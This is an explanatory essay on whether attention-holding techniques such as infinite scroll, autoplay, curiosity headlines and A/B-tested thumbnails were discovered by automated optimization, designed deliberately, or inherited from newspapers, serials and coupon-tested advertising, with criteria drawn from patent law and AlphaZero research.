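# Whether attention exploits were discovered by optimization, designed by people or inherited from older media

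## What an attention exploit is and where one can come from

Most large social media and video services earn their money from advertising, and they can show more of it the longer people stay. In 2026 regulators and courts began to treat the methods of keeping people there as a possible legal wrong in itself. In February the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender among the features at issue. TikTok rejected the findings, according to *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children* (Tamsut, 2026). In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent over the design of Instagram and YouTube, as *A Necessary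 Evil* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts. By December the Commission had also proposed two new laws. With these proposals, the term "addictive design" entered the operative provisions of an EU legislative text for the first time, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

These disputes are mostly about what the features do to people. Where the features came from is a separate, less settled question. Designers built some of them, and others are older than computers. Automated systems that try many options and keep whatever scores well may have found still others, perhaps including some that nobody had thought of.

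An attention exploit is a feature or content pattern that holds people's attention beyond what they would choose on reflection. A feature is part of the service itself, such as autoplay. A content pattern is a recurring form in the items the service carries, such as a headline that withholds the one fact the reader wants. *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) and competition authority (CNMC), similarly describes addictive design as practices intended to make people use a service longer, more often or more intensively than they might otherwise choose. But if the definition required a designer's intention, it would exclude anything found by automated search and so settle the question of origins before anyone looked at the evidence. The European Commission avoids this problem by referring to the consumer's intention instead. Its consultation on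 the Digital Fairness Act, as quoted by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes features "that make consumers spend more time and money online than intended".

### Why high engagement is not enough

Engagement is easily measured behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, comments and return visits. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, puts average use of TikTok at 137 minutes a day, up from 27 minutes in 2019. That fivefold rise could mean that the app traps people or that it got much better.

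Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain the ambiguity with a bowl of potato chips. When a party guest empties the bowl, the host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill it, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. Because the guest eats the same amount in each case, the host can't tell from that amount alone whether to refill the bowl.

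Their mathematical model makes the point exact. A user goes through a stream of items. "System 2", the reflective part of the user, gets an average value v from each item while it still wants to be there, and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item it wants to continue with probability q; otherwise it is done and gains nothing more. "System 1", the impulsive part, responds to each item with probability p, and when it does, the user goes on to the next item whether or not system 2 is done. The user therefore wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and then sits through another p/(1 − p) on impulse. The expected net benefit of a visit is

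(v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p).

Suppose a user wants ten items on average, each worth one and a half times the alternative (v = 1.5W). If p is 0.5, the user sees eleven items and comes out 4W ahead. Now the platform changes its content and sessions lengthen to fourteen items. If the content got better, so that the user wants thirteen items, the benefit rises to 5.5W. If it instead got harder to resist, so that p rose to 0.8, the benefit falls to 1W. A company that logs only session length would record the same success in both cases. If p rises further to 0.9, the benefit drops to −4W, and system 2, which looks ahead, stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

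The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it can still make them worse off because it infers their preferences from their behaviour. The model is theoretical and does not establish how often real platforms are in the chips case. It does show that identifying that case takes further evidence, such as what people say they want or what they do when a feature is removed. Even that evidence can be mixed. Dong and colleagues describe a randomized experiment in which switching off autoplay shortened viewing sessions, but participants disagreed about restoring it, since some missed the convenience and others valued the pause. Autoplay may well be an exploit for some viewers and a comfort for others, so calling a technique an exploit is a claim about some share of the people who encounter it.

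### Recommenders, tests, rewards and stopping points

A recommender predicts how each user will respond to items and selects or orders them accordingly. Engineers choose a target, such as minutes watched. The system estimates that number for many candidate items, using the person's past behaviour and that of people with similar histories, and puts the highest-scoring items first. The person's response becomes data for later predictions. This procedure does not require a theory of why an item holds attention. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that such systems drift towards quick, emotional reactions because these are more frequent than considered judgments and easier to predict. How strongly this proposed mechanism operates on a given platform has to be measured.

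An A/B test is an experiment that shows randomly chosen users different versions and compares what they do. One group might get a feed with numbered pages and another a feed without them. Because users are assigned at random, a difference in average time spent that is too large to be luck comes from the pages. The test identifies the version that raised the number, but not the reason. Like the party host, the people running it don't learn whether anyone is glad of the change.

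A variable-ratio reward comes after an unpredictable number of actions, as on a slot machine. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting addiction*, a chapter on products that encourage compulsive use, traces the principle to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose laboratory animals pressed a lever more persistently when food came unpredictably than when it came on a fixed schedule. The best-known example in games is the loot box, a random prize that the player pays for. But unpredictability alone does not make an exploit. The same chapter describes the item boxes in a 1996 Mario Kart game, which also gave out surprises, but which the designers weighted to help whoever was losing so that parents and children could race together. Nobody paid per box. Pulling down a feed to refresh it resembles a slot machine only loosely, since the number of new posts depends mostly on how much time has passed, not on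 how many times the user pulls.

A stopping point is a break, such as the end of a page or episode, where a person decides whether to go on. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove these breaks. In terms of the model above, this leaves the reflective part of the user fewer chances to influence that decision.

### Three origins, and how they mix

People may have deliberately designed a technique or inherited it from an older medium. Or optimization may have found it, meaning that an automated process compared many variants and kept those that scored well, arriving at a technique nobody had in mind at the start.

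Real cases seldom have only one of these origins. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said in 2017 that likes and comments gave users "a little dopamine hit" and that the people who built them knew they were exploiting a human weakness. Because Parker was an insider, his remark is good evidence of purpose, though he made it years afterwards. It isn't evidence that Facebook's staff invented the technique, since designers can deliberately use a very old one. Manveer Heir, who had designed games for Electronic Arts, explained the card packs in *Mass Effect 3* as a way to keep players coming back. That was also a design decision, but shops had sold sealed packs of trading cards long before.

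Every search combines variation, which produces candidates, with selection, which keeps those that score well. The winner then has to spread. The origin of a technique therefore depends on who produced the variants, who or what selected among them, and who spread the winner. Suppose an editor draws on habits of the trade to write four headlines for one story, and an A/B test picks the one that most readers click. A recommender then shows the story to a wider public, and rival editors copy the style. "Journalists designed it" and "the algorithm found it" are both partly true of that headline, but neither fully explains its origin.

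The steps also feed back into each other. *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that ranking by engagement gives creators, the people and firms who make content for a platform, a reason to cater to impulse. Selection by a machine then shapes the next round of variation by people. The paper also notes that many smaller companies copy the interfaces of the largest ones, which spreads designs without any new search.

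Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform choosing from a vast pool of content to a host who can bioengineer each chip for maximum consumption. The comparison conveys how finely a platform can select, but it could mislead readers about where the content comes from, because a recommender that picks among uploaded videos has not made any of them. The search for content that captures attention can be fully automated only where software also generates the items, as with the AI-made clickbait that Chen and colleagues mention.

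A technique can also spread widely without being strong. Lerman recounts the MusicLab experiment, in which participants rated songs by unknown artists in lists ordered by earlier downloads. A few songs got most of the downloads, but the winners changed between runs of the same setup. A song's quality, as measured among people who did not see the rankings, predicted its success poorly. A content pattern that fills a feed may likewise have spread partly through early luck.

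The origin of an attention exploit matters because it is evidence of what automated search can do. If a recommender fills a feed with a kind of story that tabloid editors had printed for a century, this shows that a machine can pick out a known exploit and spread it with little effort and at great scale. The harm to readers may be just as large as from a new exploit, but people had already discovered this one. If a recommender brought up a pattern that no editor, advertiser or psychologist had ever described, that would be evidence that blind selection on behaviour can find weaknesses people did not know they had, and a reason to expect more such finds from stronger systems. To tell which of these has happened, we have to compare the technique with prior art, meaning its earlier documented uses.

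### The range of known techniques

Researchers have compiled several inventories of designs that capture attention. Monge Roffarello and colleagues reviewed 43 papers and distilled eleven patterns, among them infinite scroll, "casino" pull-to-refresh and fake social notifications. Chen and colleagues went to the platforms themselves. In the spring and summer of 2024 they opened accounts as a 17-year-old girl in Europe on the 17 services in the EU's first list of very large online platforms, issued in 2023, from TikTok to Booking.com. They recorded their screens, stayed away for a week to see what would call them back, and finally tried to leave. They counted 583 instances of 63 designs, with twice as many on social media as on the other services. They sorted the designs into four strategies:

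- pressuring, for example with countdown timers or "streaks" that a user must keep up with a friend;
- enticing, for example with LinkedIn's offer to reveal who has viewed one's profile;
- trapping, as when logging out of TikTok took five steps;
- lulling, through automatic, low-effort designs that carry the user along.

The exact totals deserve some caution, because two coders working separately with the first version of the scheme fell short of the study's minimum agreement score of 0.6 and reached 0.715 only after the team revised it. The source of the codes matters more for the question of origins. Of the 123 codes in the team's first pass, 85 came from earlier literature and 38 from new observations. A team that starts from known patterns will mostly find those patterns and could miss an unfamiliar exploit. The researchers also recorded designs regardless of the designer's intent, which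 is sensible for a catalogue but leaves the origin of every entry open.

*ADDICT. Addictive Design in Digital Consumer Technologies* (Wiesböck, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent inventory, commissioned by the Vienna Chamber of Labour. According to IHS's *ADDICT Study Examines Addictive Design Strategies on Social Media*, the team, based at the Institute for Advanced Studies (IHS) in Vienna, reviewed 270 scientific sources, identified 29 features under nine "logics", and turned these into a 55-item questionnaire. AK EUROPA reports that the team used it to find at least 40 addiction-promoting elements each on Instagram and TikTok. The inventories' totals of eleven patterns, 29 features and 63 designs differ largely because some divide the same range of techniques more finely than others. How finely techniques are divided also affects whether one looks new.

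Seven techniques from this territory have left enough evidence to test where they came from.

- Infinite scroll: the feed loads more items as the reader nears the bottom, so the page never ends.
- Autoplay: the next video starts unless the viewer prevents it.
- Unpredictable rewards: prizes, likes or good finds arrive irregularly, on slot machines, in loot boxes and in feeds.
- Alarming headlines: the wording stresses danger, conflict or loss. Lerman cites research in which negative information draws more attention than positive, plausibly because ignoring a threat can be so costly.
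- Curiosity headlines: the wording promises a fact and holds it back until the reader clicks.
- Surprise-egg videos: someone opens one egg after another to reveal the toy inside, for an audience of small children.
- Personal matching of content: the service picks for each person what that person is likeliest to watch. Chen and colleagues found that recommendations which began with crude bait, sexual or grotesque, grew closer to the user's own interests with repeated use. Matching fits the list awkwardly, because it is a way of selecting as much as a technique, and two people whom it holds equally well may have no content pattern in common.

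## How to tell a new exploit from a rediscovered one

An exploit counts as a new discovery by automated search only if the search itself found it and nobody had documented it before. Three further checks help show how valuable the discovery is: whether a skilled practitioner would have thought it obvious, whether it beats the best that people had managed, and whether its effect lasts. Video thumbnails are a good test case for all five criteria because companies have chosen many of them through A/B tests and have described how.

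YouTube calls these pictures thumbnails, and the creator supplies them. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, a creator can upload up to three versions, and after the test every viewer sees the one with the highest watch time. Jimmy Donaldson, who runs the MrBeast channel, is YouTube's highest-paid creator, according to Creative Bloq's *Are 'shocked face' YouTube thumbnails finally over?* In September 2023 he posted that he had closed his mouth on all his thumbnails and that watch time had gone up on every video, but he gave no figures. A colleague quoted by Social Media Today said that he had wanted the mouth open and Donaldson had wanted it closed, so when A/B testing became available they tried both on about 30 videos. The colleague said the closed mouth won every time, by a small margin.

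Netflix ran a larger programme on what it calls artwork, the picture that represents a film or series in its menus. It had been using whatever the studios sent, including pictures made for roadside billboards and DVD covers. Netflix's *Selecting the best artwork for videos through A/B testing* (2021) explains how the company replaced them. The account dates from 2016, when Engadget covered it in *Netflix knows which video thumbnails you're likely to click* (2016). Creative staff and studios produced several versions for a title, and Netflix chose among them by testing them on members. In Netflix's *The Power of a Picture*, the manager Nick Nelson reports that faces with complex emotions tended to beat stoic ones, villains tended to do well in children's and action titles, and images with more than three people tended to do much worse.

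A better picture may simply help someone find a film they enjoy, so a winning image is not necessarily an exploit. The tests of origin are the same whether or not it is one.

### No prior art

An attention technique is new only if nobody described or used it before the search produced it, much as an inventor cannot patent what earlier documents already describe. By this test, the expressive face on a cover is a rediscovery. Magazines and film posters relied on it long before Netflix existed, and Nelson treats it as common knowledge that people respond to faces in every medium.

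The closed mouth is harder to judge. Portraits with closed mouths are as old as portraits, but the people who made them were not recording that a closed mouth holds an audience longer. If people have used a pattern for years without noticing that it holds attention, they learn something from a search that exposes the effect. An investigation into whether a search revealed an unknown weakness should therefore date both the earliest use of the technique and the earliest record of its effect. Patent examiners would give little weight to the difference between using a technique and knowing its effect. USPTO's *2144 Supporting a Rejection Under 35 U.S.C. 103*, a chapter of the US patent office's manual for examiners, describes a case about a laundry product that contained sugar. Older products used sugar as a filler, the applicant used it to make other ingredients compatible, and the court held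 that the new purpose made no difference.

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A search that reaches a century-old trick without copying it has found something new only in the first sense, which makes it a rediscovery. This still shows that the search has some power, provided the old trick was not already present in the candidates. Professional designers bring the habits of their trade to the images they make, so a test that picks an expressive face from their work has selected a trick they supplied rather than rediscovered it.

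Failing to find prior art is also weaker evidence than finding it. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts an example from the sociologist Robert Merton: many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries stayed unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Advertising agencies and platforms can also keep test results private, so one of them may have found a technique earlier without leaving a public record.

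### How researchers checked AlphaZero's ideas

Chess allows a stricter check because people have studied it for centuries and every game has a clear result. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people did not have.

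The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one rated 75 points higher than the other, chose different moves. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had examined and rejected, and looked for a simple direction in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the chosen line. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept.

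Many candidates applied to only one position. To remove these, the team trained an earlier, weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated each concept, then checked whether it chose AlphaZero's move more often in positions it had not seen. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

Other candidates merely restated familiar chess. To find them, the team took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, fed both sets through the network, and broke the resulting activity down into basic patterns. At one late layer AlphaZero's positions yielded 8,269 independent patterns against 7,857 for the human ones, although the raw positions were about equally varied. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept from k human patterns, and separately from k of AlphaZero's, and compared the errors:

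novelty(k) = error using human patterns − error using AlphaZero's patterns.

A concept passed only if this difference was positive for every k tested. The rule removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Finally, four top grandmasters attempted puzzles built on the surviving concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions. Afterwards, they found its moves more often. In one position, most players would keep attacking on the king's side of the board, while AlphaZero moves its queen and regroups on the other side.

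This is good evidence that self-play reached ideas outside ordinary human practice, though four players is a small number. The human data are also only a sample of moves people played, so an idea that grandmasters had considered and rejected would appear new. Many of the concepts combine familiar ingredients in new ways that go against traditional principles.

The teaching step would carry over well to attention. Researchers could show designers a set of winning images and see whether the designers' next images for other titles win more often. If so, the winning images share a pattern that a person can learn. Netflix did something like this informally when it used its finding about three people to shape the main artwork for *Orange Is the New Black*.

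### Not obvious to a skilled practitioner

A technique can lack prior art and still be a small step that anyone in the trade would have taken. US law therefore refuses a patent if the differences from earlier work would have been obvious at the time to a person with ordinary skill in the field. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007, text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency), the Supreme Court reasoned that when a field has a known problem and a limited number of predictable solutions, trying them out usually takes only ordinary skill. The court also credited the skilled person with ordinary creativity, in a passage reproduced in KEI's *A person of ordinary skill not an automaton*.

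Patent examiners also have a rule for inventions found by systematic testing, which is how A/B tests work. Under a 1955 case, *In re Aller*, finding the best value by routine experiment is not inventive when the general conditions are already known. The applicant in that case had run a known chemical process at a lower temperature and with stronger acid. The USPTO manual allows exceptions, such as when the result differs in kind and not only in degree, or when nobody knew that the variable affected the result.

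The closed mouth meets none of the criteria for a new exploit. There were only two options, the team's argument about them shows that they already thought the mouth mattered, and the gain was one of degree. The YouTube convention was an open, shocked mouth, which could be read as advice against closing it, but patent courts distinguish a preference from a warning. In a case about protective coatings, an earlier patent described thicker layers as preferable but also gave reasons to keep them thin, and the court held that it had not discouraged people from trying thinner ones.

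Netflix's limit of three people comes closer to passing the test. Nelson admits that the limit can seem counter-intuitive for a series with a large and talented cast, but he explains that a crowded picture works on a billboard and is too complex for a small screen. A designer of small advertisements could probably have predicted this.

A pattern can be obvious even if nobody can predict whether it will work. An editor who cannot say which of four headlines will win could still have written all four. A pattern is non-obvious when practitioners would not have put it among the candidates. Its long absence does not prove that it was. One patent case concerned gym weights with three handle openings, where earlier plates had one, two or four. The court held that the time that had passed without a three-hole plate was not, by itself, evidence that the idea was inventive. Evidence that others had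 tried and failed would have counted for more.

### Whether people would have shipped it anyway

The search is causally necessary if the technique would not have appeared without it. Merton's work gives a reason to start by assuming that it would have appeared anyway. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) cites a list of some 150 discoveries and inventions that people made independently of one another. A 1961 paper by Merton, quoted on the University of Turku page, had already proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, and that those made only once need a special explanation. If the same holds for attention techniques, people would sooner or later have found most of what an A/B test finds.

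But Merton also explained the limits of this inference. Historians know which scientists made a discovery, but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem without solving it. With fewer people working on it, a discovery that looks inevitable might not have come for a long time. Merton described a scientific genius as equivalent to a considerable number of lesser scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. A search algorithm fits this description quite well. The causal question is then how many practitioners, working for how long, would have reached the same technique.

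Donaldson had argued for the closed mouth before the tests began, so one person had the idea without them. The tests settled a disagreement and probably sped up the change. At Netflix, people made every candidate image, and the tests only chose among them. The rule about three people may have depended more on testing, because it came from comparing results across many titles. Designers might have reached it by experience, but without the tests they would have had less evidence to check it against.

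Investigators can look for dated design documents and rejected proposals, and they can compare competing firms. If a competitor independently ships the same technique without using optimization to search for it, optimization was not necessary to discover it.

### A gain over the best human attempt

Under the rule in USPTO's *716.02(e) Comparison With Closest Prior Art*, a patent applicant who claims an unexpected improvement has to compare the invention with the closest earlier work. Comparing an optimized design with a weaker alternative exaggerates what the search contributed. One of Netflix's earliest tests concerned *The Short Game*, a documentary about children who play competitive golf. The film's default artwork had not made it clear that the golfers were children. StreamTV Insider's *Netflix aims to break viewer browsing habits through one simple change* reports that a new image raised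 the share of members who chose to play the film by as much as 14%. Tubefilter (2016) reports a rise of at least 20% in average viewing time on a selection of titles. A designer who put the children in the picture might have captured much of the film's gain without any test.

A fair comparison tests the image an experienced editor would have picked against the image that won the original test, using new viewers. The original viewers' scores aren't enough because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. If three thumbnails are equally good, one will still come out ahead, and two times in three it will not be the one the creator would have picked. Netflix guarded against this by choosing winners with one group of members and then showing those images to later users. Total viewing rose, so the new images did more than move people from one title to another. Netflix's account doesn't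 include a figure for how the editors' own picks would have done.

Donaldson's tests had a better baseline, because both versions came from an experienced team. If the two expressions were equally effective and the tests independent, the chance of the closed mouth winning all 30 tests would be (1/2)^30, or about one in a billion. If the colleague remembers the count correctly, the effect was almost certainly real for that channel, but it was small. The choice of measure also matters. YouTube scores thumbnails by watch time because viewers who click on a misleading picture tend to leave soon afterwards.

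### An effect that outlasts first exposure

A picture can draw attention through novelty alone. A closed mouth stands out among rows of gaping ones, but only until other creators copy it. In that case the search has only rediscovered that people notice change.

To rule out novelty, a test has to run until the surprise wears off and include a comparison group whose pictures change just as often without getting better. Netflix ran tests over many months and found that changing the artwork periodically helped less than finding a better image, so novelty doesn't explain its winning images, at least over those months. YouTube's tests return results within a few days to two weeks, according to *Test & compare thumbnails*. Thirty tests of that length are strong evidence that the closed mouth worked across many videos, but much weaker evidence that it would still work a year later.

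### Four levels of description

Any technique can be described at several levels of detail, and whether it counts as new depends on the level. The same picture might be described as an expressive face on a cover, which is old, or as a closed mouth that holds viewers longer, which may be new.

| Level | In the thumbnail and artwork case | Earlier record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological mechanism | People look at faces and read emotions from them | Common knowledge | Old |
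| Form | An expressive face on a cover | Posters and magazine covers | Old |
| Exact setting | A closed mouth on one star's thumbnails | Many such portraits, but no known record of this effect | Possibly new, but obvious to try |
| Match to one person | The picture of a film likeliest to make one member press play | None for that pair of film and member | New, but only for that pair |

Creators' tests, and much of their practical argument, are about the details of a form that was settled long ago. For example, Search Engine Journal reviewed data on faces in thumbnails and concluded that how a creator shows a face matters more than whether there is one.

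Netflix had been looking for the one best image for each title, but it later began choosing an image for each of its more than 100 million members. Dezeen's *Netflix targets different film artworks to suit users' viewing habits* gives the example of *Good Will Hunting*, for which someone who mostly watches romances sees a different picture from someone who mostly watches comedies. Slides from a 2018 QCon talk describe how creative staff supply a varied set of images and software learns which one to show each member. No editor could have made those choices for so many people. But adapting a pitch to the customer is an old sales method, and the software mostly adds information about individuals. Learning that one member responds to car chases doesn't provide a new technique for influencing anyone else.

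### Two objections

Any exploit can be called old if the description is loose enough. "It appeals to emotion", for example, covers most headlines and thumbnails. On descriptions like that, one could object that nothing is ever new. Molinsky, in *Quotations in Context*, traces the remark that everything important "has been said before by somebody who did not discover it" to a 1916 address by the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead.

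Almost any discovery would fit such a description. An older description should count against novelty only if it would have helped a practitioner to produce the technique or to predict that it would beat the alternatives. "People look at faces" doesn't indicate whether the mouth should be open. That hardly matters with only two options, since anyone can try both, but it matters a great deal with millions, because a practitioner with only general knowledge would still have to search through nearly all of them. The same principle appears in patent law, where the USPTO manual cites a ruling that a document covering millions of chemical compounds does not make three particular ones obvious, especially if it points towards others.

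An effect should count as a new exploit only if it carries beyond the case in which it was found. Otherwise every A/B test would yield a discovery, since nobody had ever shown this frame of this film to this audience. Schut and colleagues threw out concepts that held for only one chess position, and an image that won once but offers no guidance about the next image should be excluded too. A winning image's effect may not carry far. For the series *Sense8*, Netflix found that the winning images varied considerably between countries. The *Aller* rule also excludes the many cases in which a new value of a familiar variable produces more of a familiar result.

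### Fixing the level before looking

Both objections depend on choosing the description after seeing the result. Boden's work suggests a remedy. The University of Sussex's *The paradox resolved?* quotes her requirement that anyone who calls an idea creative must identify the principles under which it would have been impossible. In her terms, as Sussex explains them, an idea that the familiar rules could also have produced is merely novel. A thumbnail designer's familiar rules might be to show the star, make the face large and vary the expression. Those rules could produce a face with a closed mouth, but not a picture that held viewers even though every designer saw only a meaningless texture.

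An investigator can decide what sort of description will count before the search begins, even though the pattern itself can't be described until it is found. For a form, the description could be an instruction short enough for a designer to follow and exact enough for two people to agree on which pictures fit. The investigator should also write down which rules practitioners already know, which archives to search and how far back, and whether an older use counts without a record of its effect. The same document should set the human baseline, the smallest gain worth counting and the length of the test. If the pattern emerges only from the results, the investigator can write the description from half of the winners and check it on the other half, much as Schut and colleagues kept some positions back from the network they were teaching.

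Form is the most practical level for comparing infinite scroll, curiosity headlines and most other known techniques, because old newspapers, patents and design documents record it. Comparing settings usually requires a company's test logs, and comparing personal matches requires the recommender's own data. Every technique in a comparison has to be judged at the same level. Judging autoplay by its psychological mechanism and surprise-egg videos by their exact setting would make autoplay look old and the egg videos look new, whatever their real histories.

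## The historical record of newspapers, advertising and broadcasting

Alarming headlines are easier to date than the other six techniques because libraries kept the newspapers. In September 1833 Benjamin Day began selling the New York *Sun* for one cent, when most of the city's dailies cost six. At that price the *Sun* depended on advertisers, who paid for a large readership, and Day attracted readers with short, lively reports from the police court. Other "penny papers" soon followed. They profited from whatever drew a large audience, much as apps funded by advertising do now.

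In August 1835 the *Sun* ran six articles about life on the moon. It credited the discoveries to John Herschel, a real astronomer who was working in South Africa and had made no such claims. The series first described an enormous telescope, then herds of bison-like animals and beavers that walked on two legs, and then people with bat wings. During the series, the *Sun* claimed a circulation of more than 19,000, which it called the largest in the world. The figure was the paper's own, and we can't tell how much of it was due to the hoax and how much to the low price. But the articles show that an American editor was already stretching a sensational story over several days in 1835.

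### Pulitzer, Hearst and a telegram nobody has found

Joseph Pulitzer bought the New York *World* in 1883, and William Randolph Hearst took over a rival, the New York *Journal*, in 1895. Critics called their mixture of crime, scandal, pictures and very large headlines "yellow journalism". The *Journal* was open about part of its method, writing in a November 1896 editorial that the public "is even more fond of entertainment than it is of information". It claimed in the same editorial that daily circulation had risen from 77,230 to 417,821 in Hearst's first year. W. Joseph Campbell, a historian of the American press, reproduces the editorial in a blog post, *About that Hearst quote on public's fondness for entertainment* (Campbell, 2015).

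This is better evidence of prior art than a lurid front page alone, because a publisher describes the effect as well as using it. The circulation figures add less because they were a boast, and that year's presidential election and the *Journal*'s one-cent price could also have raised sales.

The most famous story about Hearst is much weaker evidence. Hearst supposedly sent the artist Frederic Remington to Cuba, Remington cabled that there would be no war, and Hearst replied that he would furnish the war if Remington furnished the pictures. National Geographic (2019) recounts the exchange, but Campbell concludes that Hearst almost certainly made no such promise. The telegram has never turned up, and there was already a war for Remington to draw, because Cubans were fighting Spanish rule. According to the blog post *Yellow Journalism Did Not Cause the Spanish-American War* (2019), Spanish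 censors would not have let the message through, and the journalist who first told the story was in Europe at the time.

In *No, 'Salon' — Hearst's yellow journalism didn't cause war with Spain*, Campbell (2015) also disputes the larger claim behind the anecdote, calling it a media myth that Hearst's paper provoked the war.

After the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour in February 1898, the *Journal*'s front page blamed an enemy, although Campbell told PolitiFact that the cause is still disputed today. The headline is a clear early case of an editor choosing the most alarming of several explanations. Campbell's correction concerns how much influence such headlines had. Historians have good reason to reject the story that sensational papers once pushed a country into war, so it is a poor basis for arguing that a feed full of similar material must be at least as dangerous.

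### Crime and conflict in the news

The preference for bad news continued after the yellow press. *Attracted but Unsatisfied* (Stanca, Gui and Gallucci, 2012) cites content studies, including one of Dutch television news from 1995 to 2001, as evidence that producers had put more violence, crime, accidents and disasters on air to attract viewers. It also observes that most of the features that catch attention involuntarily had already been listed in research on what makes a story newsworthy, such as a 1977 analysis of crime reporting in the British press. Editors had evidently learned many of these features from experience.

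Audiences often favour negative news. *The revealed demand for hard versus soft news* combines Italian viewing figures with the content of news programmes to see when people switched away. Viewers left "soft", lighter stories more readily than "hard" ones, and they switched less during reports of crime, accidents and disasters. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) summarises many earlier studies in which readers favoured negative articles, and reports a similar pattern in what people share online.

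Viewers who stay with a report about a disaster may not be making a mistake, since they may need the information. Stanca and colleagues therefore compared what people watched with what they said they wanted. They gave 137 Italian students ten minutes with a computer-simulated television, on which they could switch freely between three programmes: a costume serial, a talk show and a documentary. For about half of the students, the talk show contained a row with insults and intimidation. For the rest, it contained a calm conversation from earlier in the same episode.

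| Measure for the talk show | Calm version | Version with the row |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent watching it | 33% | 43% |
| Share they would want in another ten minutes | 36% | 38% |
| Rating of its quality, out of ten | 5.75 | 4.88 |

The row raised viewing by about a third but hardly changed how much of the programme the students wanted to watch. They were no more satisfied with the talk show, and somewhat less satisfied with the session as a whole. This comes close to directly demonstrating an attention exploit as defined here, with a technique that talk-show producers were already using. The students answered anonymously and estimated their own viewing time accurately, which makes social pressure to condemn the row a less likely explanation for their answers.

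However, the study's increase in viewing only just reached statistical significance. The two clips also came from different parts of the episode, so they may have differed in more than the insults. The question about another ten minutes is an imperfect measure of what the students had wanted in the first ten, since someone can enjoy one row and not want a second, and the students did rate the version with the row as more amusing.

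### Cliffhangers

A cliffhanger ends an instalment at a moment of danger or uncertainty so that the audience comes back to learn what happened. The device is far older than broadcasting. In the frame story of the *Thousand and One Nights*, Scheherazade stays alive by breaking off each night's tale before the end. Nineteenth-century magazines made the practice commercial by selling novels in weekly or monthly parts. Thomas Hardy's *A Pair of Blue Eyes*, serialised in 1872 and 1873, left a character hanging from a cliff between two instalments. Film serials adopted the method in the early twentieth century. In 1980 the American soap opera *Dallas* ended a season with the shooting of its leading villain, and viewers had to wait until the autumn to learn who did it.

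Curiosity headlines use the same basic form as cliffhangers on a smaller scale, but they require only one click, while Hardy's readers had to wait a month and buy another magazine. The wait also gave them time to decide whether they cared. A cliffhanger gives people a reason to return after a stopping point, whereas autoplay removes the stopping point. A service that automatically starts the next episode after a cliffhanger therefore combines autoplay with a technique that is centuries old.

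Writers learned the cliffhanger from published serials, named it and taught it to one another, so a screenwriter who uses it today has almost certainly inherited it. Whether it counts as an exploit is less certain and depends on the audience, because many people enjoy suspense and choose serials for it.

### How advertisers tested headlines by counting coupons

Editors and novelists could see how many copies they sold, but a sales figure covers a whole issue. *Scientific Advertising* (1923), by the leading American copywriter Claude Hopkins, explains how mail-order advertisers got a finer measure. The book became a standard text in the trade.

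The method worked as follows. An advertiser printed a coupon in each advertisement, offering a sample, a booklet or the product itself. Each version carried its own "key", a mark that identified the advertisement a reply had come from. Clerks counted the coupons that arrived in the post, and the advertiser divided the price of the space by the number of replies:

cost per reply = cost of the advertisement ÷ number of coupons returned.

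To compare two headlines, the advertiser ran both, worked out this figure for each and kept the cheaper one. A new headline replaced it only if it was cheaper still. Hopkins describes firms comparing pictures, sizes and arguments in the same way, and agencies recording returns on thousands of separate advertisements for a single line of goods.

Advertisements for the same product could differ greatly in cost per reply. Hopkins describes one for a five-dollar article that brought in replies at 85 cents each. A second writer offered a version he thought was better, and its replies cost $14.20 each. A third writer's version averaged 41 cents over two years. At 250,000 replies a year, the drop from 85 to 41 cents would save $110,000 a year. Hopkins adds that an advertiser's own judgment is often wrong nine times in ten. In another case, a man selling incubators enlarged his advertisement by half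 to fit in a picture of a row of chickens. The picture brought no extra sales, so each reply cost 50% more.

Hopkins was selling the method as well as describing it, and he called advertising an exact science in the book. He didn't give the number of replies behind each figure, so readers can't check how much was luck. Keyed advertisements also weren't a randomized experiment. If two headlines ran in different months or different magazines, the readers differed too. Advertisers later reduced this problem with the split run, in which the printer alternated two versions of an advertisement in copies of the same issue. Neighbours who bought the same newspaper might then see different headlines, much as two users of a website do in an A/B test.

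John Caples, another copywriter, centred this work on headlines. In *Tested Advertising Methods* (1932), he argued that tests protect a business from an advertising manager whose favourite ideas may be doing harm, in a passage quoted by the Spanish-language trade publication Mercado Negro. In the 1920s he had written one of the best-known headlines in advertising history, for a mail-order piano course. It began "They Laughed When I Sat Down at the Piano" and broke off just as the narrator started to play, so readers had to go on to the text to learn how the guests reacted.

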